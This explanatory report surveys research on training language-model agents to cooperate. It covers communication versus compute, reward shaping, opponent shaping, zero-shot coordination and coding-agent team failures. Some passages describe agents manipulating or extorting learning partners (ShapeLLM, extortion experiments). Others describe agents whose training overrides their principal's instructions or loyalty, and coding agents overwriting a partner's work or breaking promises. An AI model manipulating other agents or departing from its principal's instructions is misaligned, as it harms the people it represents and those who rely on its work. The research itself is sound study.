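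The orchestrator can learn to write clearer assignments and to make better use of the subagents' reports, but the subagents are frozen, so they don't learn to write better reports.

### Better communication or more computation?

A team usually uses more computation than a single agent, which could explain much of the team's advantage. To control for this, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of prompted team the same budget of thinking tokens (the text a model writes to itself before it answers). They tested Qwen3, a DeepSeek model and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on questions that required combining several facts.

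With 500 thinking tokens, single agents answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average, while teams that debated reached 38.0% and teams that worked in sequence 37.6%. Single agents were the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. At that budget, debating teams answered 37.0% correctly and single agents 29.0%, but 100 tokens were too few for either to reason usefully.

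Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason as well. If one agent has the full context and another receives a message based on it, the message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does:

*information in the context about the answer ≥ information in the message about the answer*

An ideal reader of the whole context can therefore do at least as well as any reader of the messages. But real models overlook facts in long or cluttered contexts, so a team can outperform a single agent if each member has a short, clean context. The argument also doesn't apply when no single agent could have all the information, such as when two robots have cameras in different aisles.

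Kimi K2.5's results fit this explanation. The single agent scored 60.6% on BrowseComp with no way to manage its context, and 74.9% when the Kimi Team let it discard old material whenever its context filled up. That cut the orchestrator's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The Kimi Team itself describes delegation as a form of context management.

Even those 3.5 points may not come from better communication. Critical steps measure delay, so extra subagents working in parallel don't add to the count unless one of them is the slowest. In Kimi's BrowseComp tests, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100. A fair test would compare the trained team with a single agent and with a team that lacked the training, giving each the same total number of tokens.

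On some tasks, adding a second agent helps more than giving one agent better advice. Yuan and colleagues tested agents on a job with interdependent parts and a limit of 50 steps, where sending a message used up a step. One agent succeeded 3% of the time, and two agents succeeded 27% of the time. A single agent that could consult a stronger model without limit still did worse than two agents without that help. With unlimited advice, two agents succeeded 63% of the time, but three or four did worse than two because they spent too many steps coordinating.

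These comparisons mostly involve teams that weren't trained to cooperate, so they don't rule out gains from training. The best evidence for such gains comes from experiments like Chen and colleagues', which keep the team and the budget the same and change only how the agents learn. Their method's 8-point lead over MAGRPO on MATH500 cannot come from additional agents, but it could come from a better solver as much as from better plans.

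### Shorter messages and messages without words

Tokens cost money and take time to generate, so developers have a reason to penalise long messages. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) trained teams by rewarding quality and speed and penalising redundant turns, overlong messages and reopening settled questions. They report 20–35% fewer turns and about 18–22% fewer tokens at similar or better quality. On writing tasks, when they removed the penalty, turns rose from 8.3 to 10.6 and the quality score fell from 98.7% to 96.1%.

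These figures need independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues' paper also reports 98.7% for writing and a threefold gain in speed among its main results, although the two papers describe different tasks.

Counting turns and tokens doesn't show whether a person can still follow the conversation. A length penalty removes whatever the receiver doesn't need, including greetings, repetition, and explanations that only an outside reader would need. "Column renamed, see 14" may be enough for an agent that has read item 14 but useless to an auditor who hasn't. Training that rewards only success and brevity gives agents no reason to avoid the kind of language drift that the 2017 negotiators showed. Liu and colleagues' setup of MAGRPO has no penalty for moving away from the original model's language.

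The Kimi Team saw a related effect in a model's private reasoning. Training that alternated between limited and unlimited budgets cut the output by 25–30% with little loss of accuracy, and the model repeated its checks and routine calculations less often. A person can use those repeated steps to find a mistake, even if they are redundant for the model.

Qiu and colleagues keep a separate, plain-language running summary of decisions and obstacles that all the agents can see. People can read this summary even if the agents' messages become terse. But an auditor who relies on it has to trust that it matches what the agents told each other.

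Agents can also send each other their internal states, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text, instead of words. DIAL did this with a single number during training. A language model can send far more, such as the stored results of reading a long document, so that the receiver doesn't have to read it too. In principle, this also preserves information that the sender would not have put into words, which reduces the loss that Tran and Kiela describe.

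Yuan and colleagues point out that methods for exchanging internal states need access to the inside of the models and close coordination between the machines that run them. Text works between models of different designs, including commercial ones that accept only text. A developer who controls every agent in a team could still have them exchange internal states, but would have to translate those states before anyone could check what the agents had told each other.

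## How can agents with conflicting interests be trained to cooperate?

In the component shortage, two loyal agents both stockpile, and each firm gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3. Training each agent harder on its own firm's payoff would only reinforce the stockpiling. Developers can instead change the reward, teach an agent to account for how its partner will learn, or vary the partners it trains with. Researchers have also trained a single agent to talk others into cooperating.

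Even after agents learn to cooperate in training, a selfish partner may be able to exploit them, and agents that cooperate only because it benefits them may stop when the payoffs change.

### Giving weight to the other agent's payoff

The most direct method adds the other agent's payoff to the reward:

*reward = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other agent's payoff*

At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = 0.5 both agents earn the average of the two payoffs, so they are playing a common-payoff game.

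Suppose the other agent cooperates. If this agent also cooperates, both get a payoff of 3, so its reward is 3 at any α. If it defects, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other agent gets 0, so its reward is 5(1 − α). Cooperating earns more reward when 3 is greater than 5(1 − α), which is true when α is above 0.4.

If the other agent defects, cooperating gives this agent 0 and the other 5, for a reward of 5α. Defecting gives both agents 1, for a reward of 1, so cooperating is better when α is above 0.2.

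Cooperating is therefore better regardless of what the other agent does, but only above 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. In the stable outcomes in this range, one firm gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so the agents need a convention to decide which of them gives way.

A selfish partner can exploit an agent with a high α. The partner stockpiles every time and gets 5, while the trained agent keeps cooperating because, at α = 0.45, it earns a reward of 2.25 for being exploited and only 1 for defecting. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) considered rewarding one of two agents with the sum of both payoffs. In the resulting equilibrium, that agent cooperated while the other defected.

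This method does change which outcomes training favours, because it gives the agent a reason to cooperate even in a last round, when nobody can punish it for defecting. But it also makes the agent less loyal to its principal. When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggle over a price, each dollar one client gains comes from the other. At α = 0.4, an agent that wins a dollar for its client earns a reward of only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At α = 0.5, its reward doesn't depend on the price.

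The formula also requires both payoffs in comparable units. In a simulation, the developer can look up the payoffs. Outside a simulation, the agent may have to rely on what its counterpart reports, and the counterpart has an incentive to exaggerate.

### Rewarding fair results

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes the version for learning agents as a way to redefine self-interest so that it takes in a wider group. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) expresses it as an angle:

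*reward angle = arctan(typical payoff of the others ÷ own payoff)*

The angle is 0° if the others get nothing, 45° if everyone gets the same, and 90° if only the others gain. The developer picks a target angle, and the training program subtracts a penalty from the agent's payoff. The penalty grows with the distance from the target, and a weight, *w*, scales it.

Such an agent with a target of 45° behaves quite differently from one that maximises a weighted sum. Defecting against a cooperator produces an angle of 0°, which is 45° (0.79 radians) from the target. If *w* is above about 2.5, the penalty exceeds the 2 points the agent gains by defecting, so it cooperates. Cooperating with a defector also misses the target by 45° and earns the agent nothing, so it defects in that case.

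Inequity aversion, a model from behavioral economics, leads to the same pattern. It subtracts something whenever the payoffs are unequal:

*reward = own payoff − a × (amount the other is ahead) − b × (amount the agent is ahead)*

Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 5*b*, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if *b* is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5*a*, which is always less than the 1 from defecting.

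| What the agent maximises | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| Weighted sum, α between 0.2 and 0.4 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Weighted sum, α above 0.4 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Own payoff with inequity aversion, *b* above 0.4 | Cooperate | Defect |

Fair-minded agents are harder to exploit, but two of them can get stuck in mutual defection. It gives them equal payoffs, just as mutual cooperation does, so if both start out defecting, neither has a reason to stop. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with a preference for fairness, drawing on research into how people cooperate in such dilemmas. The formulas above suggest why a mixture might help. With α = 0.3, *b* just over 0.1 is enough to make the agent return cooperation, and *a* just over 0.1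 is enough to stop it cooperating with a defector.

### Rewarding predictability

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, took a different approach and rewarded agents for doing what their neighbours expected. They call this expectation alignment, and it resembles the way animals in a swarm or herd adjust to those nearby. The formula is:

*bonus = −(average distance between the agent's next observation and the observation its neighbours predicted)*

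*total reward = reward from the task + β × bonus*

The weight β is 1 divided by the number of values in an observation, and the average includes the agent itself. An agent can't access its neighbours' expectations, so it estimates them using a network it trains to predict its own next observation from its current observation and action. It feeds this network only the part of the scene that a given neighbour can also see, and treats the result as that neighbour's expectation.

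Ma and colleagues tested the method mostly in a simple two-dimensional world in which each agent saw only what was near it. The table gives average rewards. The curiosity bonus does the opposite of expectation alignment and pays agents for reaching states they predicted badly. Both bonuses came in several variants, and the table shows the best one for each task:

| Task | Task reward only | With curiosity | With expectation alignment |
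|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three goals | 139.1 | 133.9 | 155.9 |
| Four agents of different size and speed cover four goals | 284.4 | 286.2 | 311.7 |
| Two agents keep two adversaries from a goal | 4.6 | 11.9 | 19.5 |
| Two agents escape two pursuers | −4.7 | −3.6 | −2.5 |

Agents often headed for the same goal without the bonus but tended to spread out with it. Some of these gains could be due to chance, since each figure averages five training runs and the 139.1 has a standard error of 13.6. With six agents of different sizes and speeds, curiosity did better than expectation alignment, perhaps because a mixed group is hard to predict.

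The teammates in these tasks shared a reward, so they had to coordinate but had no conflicting interests. Predictability helps a partner, but it can be a weakness against an opponent. In tasks with adversaries, Ma and colleagues rewarded agents for being surprising instead of predictable, and this variant did best in both such tasks in the table.

The bonus would not solve the component shortage, because an agent that always stockpiles is perfectly predictable and would collect the full bonus. The formula also doesn't fully match the idea. The prediction network already receives the agent's action as an input, so the bonus measures whether the action's result was surprising, and only indirectly whether the choice was.

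### Allowing for how a partner learns

Repeated interaction gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate. In tit-for-tat, an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, a partner that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat agent earns 3 points per round, for a total of 30. A partner that always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

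Agents that learn independently rarely learn to cooperate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gave each −2. Independent learners learned tit-for-tat in only 20.8% of 50 runs, and their average payoff was −1.98. Each agent treated the other's behavior as fixed, and against most fixed partners, defecting slightly more often raises an agent's payoff.

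Their method, LOLA, makes each agent allow for its partner's next step of learning:

1. The agent calculates how its partner's weights will change in the next update, given how both agents behave now.
2. It estimates its own return after that update.
3. It adjusts its own weights to raise this later return.

The rule adds a term to the ordinary update:

*change in own weights = δ × [ordinary gradient + η × (effect of the partner's weights on own return) × (effect of own weights on the partner's direction of learning)]*

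Here δ and η are the two agents' step sizes. The added term favours policies that steer the partner's learning to the agent's benefit. A partner learns to cooperate with an agent that plays tit-for-tat, but it learns to defect against one that always cooperates, because defecting earns it a higher reward.

With LOLA, 81.0% of runs ended in tit-for-tat and the average payoff rose to −1.06. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, those figures were 66.4% and −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents in a game where two players collect red and blue coins. Taking a coin of the partner's colour costs the partner 2 points. Ordinary learners took whatever coin they could reach, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when an agent had to infer its partner's policy from behaviour, as it would if the partner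 belonged to another company.

A LOLA agent is rewarded only for its own payoff. Paired with an ordinary learner, it earned −1.28 per round and its partner −1.54, so it used its influence to earn more than its partner. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. A more elaborate version that expects its partner to use LOLA gained nothing against a LOLA agent, and both did slightly worse. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA only against exploiters that learn by following gradients. They expect that other methods could exploit it unless LOLA is an equilibrium among learning rules.

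*COLA* (2022) identifies an inconsistency in LOLA. Each agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. The agents then try to shape their partners without adapting to being shaped, which the paper calls "arrogant" behavior.

#### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the idea to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. One agent, the shaper, plays five episodes of 20 rounds each against a partner that updates its weights after every episode. The shaper sees a running count of past outcomes and updates its own weights only after all five episodes, so training rewards it for its effect on the partner's learning without calculating the partner's update. Both agents used Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and chose actions by writing a single token, so they could not talk.

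Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 each per round. A shaper earned 3.96 while its partner earned 0.10, although the partner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper cooperated just often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself. An agent that keeps learning from its encounters can be manipulated this way even by an agent without access to its weights.

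The same technique can help both agents when cooperation is also in the shaper's interest. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other not to join does better hunting a hare. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and earned 1.30 on average. With a shaper, both agents hunted stags and earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it did best under mutual cooperation. Its partner's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86, although the partner's own incentives had not changed.

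*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more restrained result with Advantage Alignment, another method from this family. The agents, based on a model with 7 billion weights, cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated, and defected against one that always defected. In a game of trust, they also avoided exploitation by agents trained selfishly with a multi-agent version of GRPO.

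### Training against varied partners

LOLA needs assumptions about how a partner learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, drops these assumptions and varies the partners instead. Agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma at a time. Each agent got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and its partner lost 1.

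Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy had one probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out from their partner's moves alone which kind of partner they had.

The agents learned to cooperate with one another under both training methods the researchers tried, with ten runs each. They learned to defect if the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also if the researchers told them who their partner was. Withholding information about the partner thus made the agents more cooperative, which is odd at first sight. Weis and colleagues explain it with a series of separate experiments:

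1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during the game and switch to whatever paid best against it.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding its partner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. With one training method, it averaged about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation.
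3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative.

Training with varied partners therefore makes agents adaptable, and adaptable agents respond to pressure from their partners. An agent that knows who its partner is doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner can influence it much less.

With the simpler training method, some pairs of extorters reached cooperation but later fell back into mutual defection. Cooperation depends on the partner's ability to retaliate. Nothing in the training rewarded an agent for its partner's payoff, and the agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that didn't respond tit-for-tat, so a partner that cooperated unconditionally would have fared badly.

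Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the game from round to round, though VentureBeat described them as language models. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect in language models by using standard methods such as GRPO with a mix of partners that have different prompts and weights. This is plausible, since language models also adapt to what they read, but the researchers did not test it in this experiment.

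### Spreading cooperation from one trained agent

All of these methods require control over an agent's training, but developers rarely control the other agents that theirs will meet. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng et al., 2026) tests whether one trained agent, called a seed, can make untrained agents more cooperative just by talking to them.

The agents played the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points. If both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count three, five and ten times as much, which makes defecting more tempting.

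A larger model, Kimi-K2, wrote examples of an agent arguing for cooperation in five stories, such as one about a vaccine-sharing programme. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to imitate them. In three new stories, teams of Qwen agents without this training cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a trained agent, called a seed, raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five seeds cooperated in 95.6% of rounds. One seed among four Llama agents also raised cooperation, from about 65% to 92%.

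The effect of a single seed varied a lot with the story. In a separate test with five runs per condition, it raised cooperation from 32% to only 36% in a trade war, but from 38% to 80% in a dispute over computer chips. In teams of ten, one seed brought cooperation to at least 98% in both stories. Adding one control agent, trained on general reasoning instead of cooperation, raised the rate to 41%, so some of a single seed's effect may not come from what it learned about cooperating. Adding more control agents did not raise the rate further.

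#### Do the seeds persuade the others?

Some untrained agents changed their votes after the discussion. With one seed in the team, Hsing and colleagues counted 61 shifts towards cooperation and 28 away from it. In another test, where seeds could announce their vote but not argue for it, cooperation with one seed was 38% instead of 62%. The researchers take this as confirmation that the arguments matter.

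The rest of that test makes this conclusion doubtful. Four seeds are a majority in a team of five, so they can make it cooperate without persuading anyone, yet the reported cooperation rate with four silent seeds was only 50%. The silent seeds may have stopped voting for cooperation. Or the figure may cover both teams, with the seeds' team always cooperating and the other always defecting, which would also explain why the teams' combined score was zero. Neither explanation involves teammates who would have cooperated if they had heard better arguments.

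Some of the cooperation continued without the seeds. When untrained agents replaced three seeds, the cooperation rate fell from 100% to 82.5%. The new team could still see the results of earlier rounds, so it may simply have continued a successful pattern.

The same channel can spread defection. When an agent trained to argue against cooperation was put among untrained Llama agents, their cooperation rate fell from 62% to 13%. In 2026, cheating also spread between agents outside such games.

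Cooperation spread much less when agents met in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulated world, 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and have to trade for what they lack. Either side can break a deal. Neutral, untrained agents completed 34.8% of their trades with each other when there were no seeds, and 34.5%, 30.2% and 38.2% when seeds made up 20%, 40% and 50% of the population. Late in the simulation, the neutral agents clearly improved only with 50% seeds, completing 55.3% of trades compared with 17.9% without seeds.

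Hsing and colleagues also report a trade success rate in Sugarscape of 91.5% for trained agents and 21.6% for untrained agents. Each population was either entirely trained or entirely untrained, so the result shows that the training carried over to a new setting but not that cooperation spread.

#### What happens against a selfish team?

The seeds are easy to exploit by design. Their training data kept only examples in which the agent argued for cooperation whatever the opponents had done, and excluded those that called for retaliation. If a seed convinces its team to cooperate in all ten rounds against a team that always defects, its team loses 150 points with the multipliers, compared with 75 if it had always defected too.

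The researchers measure success by adding the two teams' scores, so they don't count it as a failure when one team exploits the other. The total is then 0, compared with −150 when both defect. A seed that talks its team into being exploited therefore improves on mutual defection by this measure, at its own team's expense. Tit-for-tat would limit the damage to the first round, but the filter was designed to exclude that strategy.

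Of all these methods, this one may come closest to changing an agent's disposition. When whole populations were compared in Sugarscape, every agent was prompted to exploit others, but the trained ones still mostly traded honestly. Honest trade also served them well, with 85% surviving to old age compared with 13% of the untrained agents, so it is unclear whether they had learned concern for others or just a better strategy. Either way, the training could override a prompt, so an agent whose principal told it to drive a hard bargain might not do so.

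## How well do agents cooperate with partners they did not train with?

Two agents with the same goal can still fail to cooperate because each learned to work with a different partner. Researchers detect this by comparing an agent's scores in self-play and cross-play. In self-play, the agent plays with a copy of itself or a partner from the same training run. In cross-play, it plays with an agent from a separate run. An agent can score almost perfectly in self-play and close to zero in cross-play.

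In zero-shot coordination, agents must cooperate successfully at their first meeting, with no chance to practise together or agree on anything beforehand. Two self-driving cars from different manufacturers face this problem when they meet in a narrow street.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a simple version of the problem in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They get a reward only if they both pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

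Agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and they earn 1 every time. A pair trained in another run may settle on a different lever. Because the nine levers differ only in position, two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if they both pulled the tenth lever, which would be the better choice for strangers even if it paid only 0.12. Ordinary training steers agents away from the tenth lever because a pair that trains together can earn 1 by settling on one of the others.

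### Training without arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on choices that could just as well have gone another way. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping levers 3 and 7 is a symmetry because both pay 1. Swapping lever 3 with the tenth is not. Training works as follows:

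1. Before each practice game, the training program picks a random symmetry for each agent and relabels that agent's observations and actions.
2. The agents play. An agent that chooses "lever 3" may actually pull lever 7, while its partner's "lever 3" is lever 5.
3. The algorithm updates the agents from the reward as usual.

The two methods therefore maximise different quantities:

*self-play: return of (agent 1's policy, agent 2's policy)*

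*Other-Play: average over symmetries of the return of (agent 1's policy, relabelled version of agent 2's policy)*

An agent that always chooses "lever 3" now matches its partner in one of nine games on average, as often as it would with a partner it did not train with. The tenth lever keeps its label under every symmetry, so choosing it still earns 0.9. In the experiment, agents trained this way chose the tenth lever and still earned 0.9 with partners from other training runs.

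Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, another can do no better than to use it too, as long as the levers have no meaningful labels. But the method can fail if only one of them uses it. For example, an Other-Play agent gets no reward when paired with a self-play agent that always chooses lever 3.

#### Results in a card game

The researchers also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other hints about a card's colour or number and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, so swapping them is a symmetry. For each method, the researchers trained twelve agents with different network designs and random starting points, and then paired them:

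| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The ordinary agents developed private codes. One used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run read the same hint as "play your second card". Training agents on the extra task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable helped even more than Other-Play did, perhaps because it tied their play to facts about the cards.

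Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so compatibility between near-identical training runs poorly predicts how well an agent will play with people.

Other-Play removes only the arbitrary choices that its symmetries cover. An agent can still use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", because that code stays the same however the colours are swapped. Developers also have to supply the symmetries, which are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead train agents at successive levels, each learning to respond to the agent one level below. Hu and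 colleagues had tried this idea without success, but it gave competitive results when Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at once. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way to learn the symmetries. In Hanabi, this method found eleven transformations that barely affect the score, with policies averaging 23.59 before them and 23.34 after.

### Language models and unwritten conventions

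Language models' shared language and knowledge might help them predict what an unfamiliar partner will do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine small games. In one, an agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first agent can signal with a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal. Either agent can also end the game for a reward of 1 point or less.

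Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. If *p* is the probability that both agents read the light the same way, signalling earns on average:

*10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10*

This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 75%, and strangers have no grounds for that much confidence.

Pairs of models from different developers mostly took the risk and scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro noted in its reasoning that nothing favoured either code, but then used "light on" for the cat. GPT-5.2 treated the opposite code as natural. Gemini coordinated with copies of itself because it always made the same choice, much as a self-play agent always picks the same lever.

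Some models failed in a more basic way. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Agents cooperated less well when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched on the light for both animals. The models acted as if they could rely on a copy to share their idea of the natural code, but they had no consistent idea of what that code was.

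Words can also give agents too many ways to coordinate. In a variant of the lever game, one lever gave a slightly higher reward (1.01) than the rest, and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either rule works if both agents follow it. Agents also often choose alphabetical order, but that differs between languages. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

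Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text and put it in all their agents' prompts. Their handwritten version tells agents to avoid any choice that depends on a convention that could equally have been reversed. With it, the models consistently removed the wall. It also reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But in games where agents could have built up a convention as they played, the text led them to choose the safe option instead.

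### Four reasons a team can fail

A missing convention is only one way for a team to fail. The causes are easier to tell apart by asking what would have prevented the failure:

| What failed | Example | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Two agents have instructions that cannot both be carried out | Compatible instructions |
| Conventions | Two agents want to match but pull different levers | A rule agreed in advance |
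| Information sharing | An agent renames a database column and tells nobody | Giving every agent the relevant facts |
| Trust | An agent ignores a true report or believes a false one | A way to check reports |

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known classification of team failures. Six experts read records of language-model teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 kinds under three headings: system design, "inter-agent misalignment" and checking of results. A summary of the work, *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, attributes 44.2% of failures to system design and 32.3% to inter-agent misalignment. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives about 42% and 37%, based on an earlier version of the 2025 paper.

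*ToMAS* (2026) explains inter-agent misalignment as failing to track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. The term here doesn't mean that the agents have different goals. According to *LumiMAS* (2025), the category includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, losing track of the conversation, drifting from the task, and acting against one's own stated reasoning. An agent that ignores input may not trust the sender, or it may have overlooked the message.

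These percentages describe systems built on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are out of date as estimates for current agents. Lists of failures also lack a comparison with successes, so a habit that appears in most failed discussions may be just as common in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer classification, acknowledges that it has this limit because it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

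### Pairs of coding agents

Programming allows a better comparison because researchers can give the same work to one agent or to two and test the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The agents worked in separate copies of the program and could message each other. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to add both features.

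Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still fail because they had never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts. In 42% of them, an agent acted as if work its partner had clearly announced did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26%, communication broke down, such as when questions went unanswered.

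Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents cooperate poorly partly because they don't trust their partners. Developers train models to doubt claims they can't verify. This is sensible with users who may be trying to mislead them, but an agent in a separate copy can't verify its partner's claims. This is a hypothesis, and the experiment did not vary the agents' training to test it.

The problem has outlasted those models. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents requests from two different people. Some pairs of requests required clashing changes to the same code, although a solution satisfying both existed. In others, the two parts had to fit together. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests:

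| Arrangement | Clashing changes | Parts that must fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

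The requests could be reconciled, so incompatible goals did not cause the agents' failures. Giving each agent the other's request recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the agents had not shared enough information. Agents with a message channel could have passed on their requests themselves. They usually discussed the right piece of code, but about a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only 21–23% of messages before their first edit. Six combinations of other models and coding programs showed the same drop, from 60% to 19% on average for clashing changes.

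Conventions mattered too. Among pairs whose agents knew each other's requests, those that named one agent as the owner of the disputed code succeeded in 61% of runs, while the others succeeded in 29%.

Giving agents more information sometimes made cooperation worse. When agents worked in turn, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 15% of handovers without a record of who had changed what, and in 30% when agents could see one. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared their partner's edits with their own request, mistook them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them.

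Mediratta and colleagues picked tasks that require coordination, so their results don't measure how often such clashes occur in ordinary work. Simple tools can prevent some of them. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) gave coding agents a shared list where they could claim tasks. The share of completed work that duplicated a teammate's fell from 78% to zero, and the number of different tasks completed per round more than tripled.

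### Larger groups in one codebase

Anthropic's experiment with groups of agents writing a computer game also shows how a good score can hide a lack of cooperation. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours with a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes that ended up in the main version, and how much of the files an agent worked on had been written by others.

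Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often abandoned conflicting changes. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high acceptance rate while sharing files relatively often.

Keeping to separate files is a convention that helps when the work splits into independent parts, but not when agents must build parts that depend on one another. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and every group made a bad game. Anthropic attributes the games' quality partly to the models' poor taste in games, so the finished games are weak evidence of how well the agents coordinated.

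### When each agent knows something different

Teams can also fail even when their members can talk freely. Suppose four agents are choosing between two suppliers, North and South. All four know the same three facts in favour of North, and each also knows a different fact in favour of South. Together they have four facts for South and three for North, but each agent alone has three for North and only one for South. If they vote on first impressions, they will unanimously choose the wrong supplier.

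Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic tested it with groups of four agents, which discussed decisions such as hiring or buying property and then voted. Groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups using the other models did so in 17–36%, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

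The agents had the same goal and could make the decision, so they failed because of what they shared or how they weighed it. An agent may never mention its private fact, or may mention it but give in when the others disagree. The vote alone doesn't show which happened.

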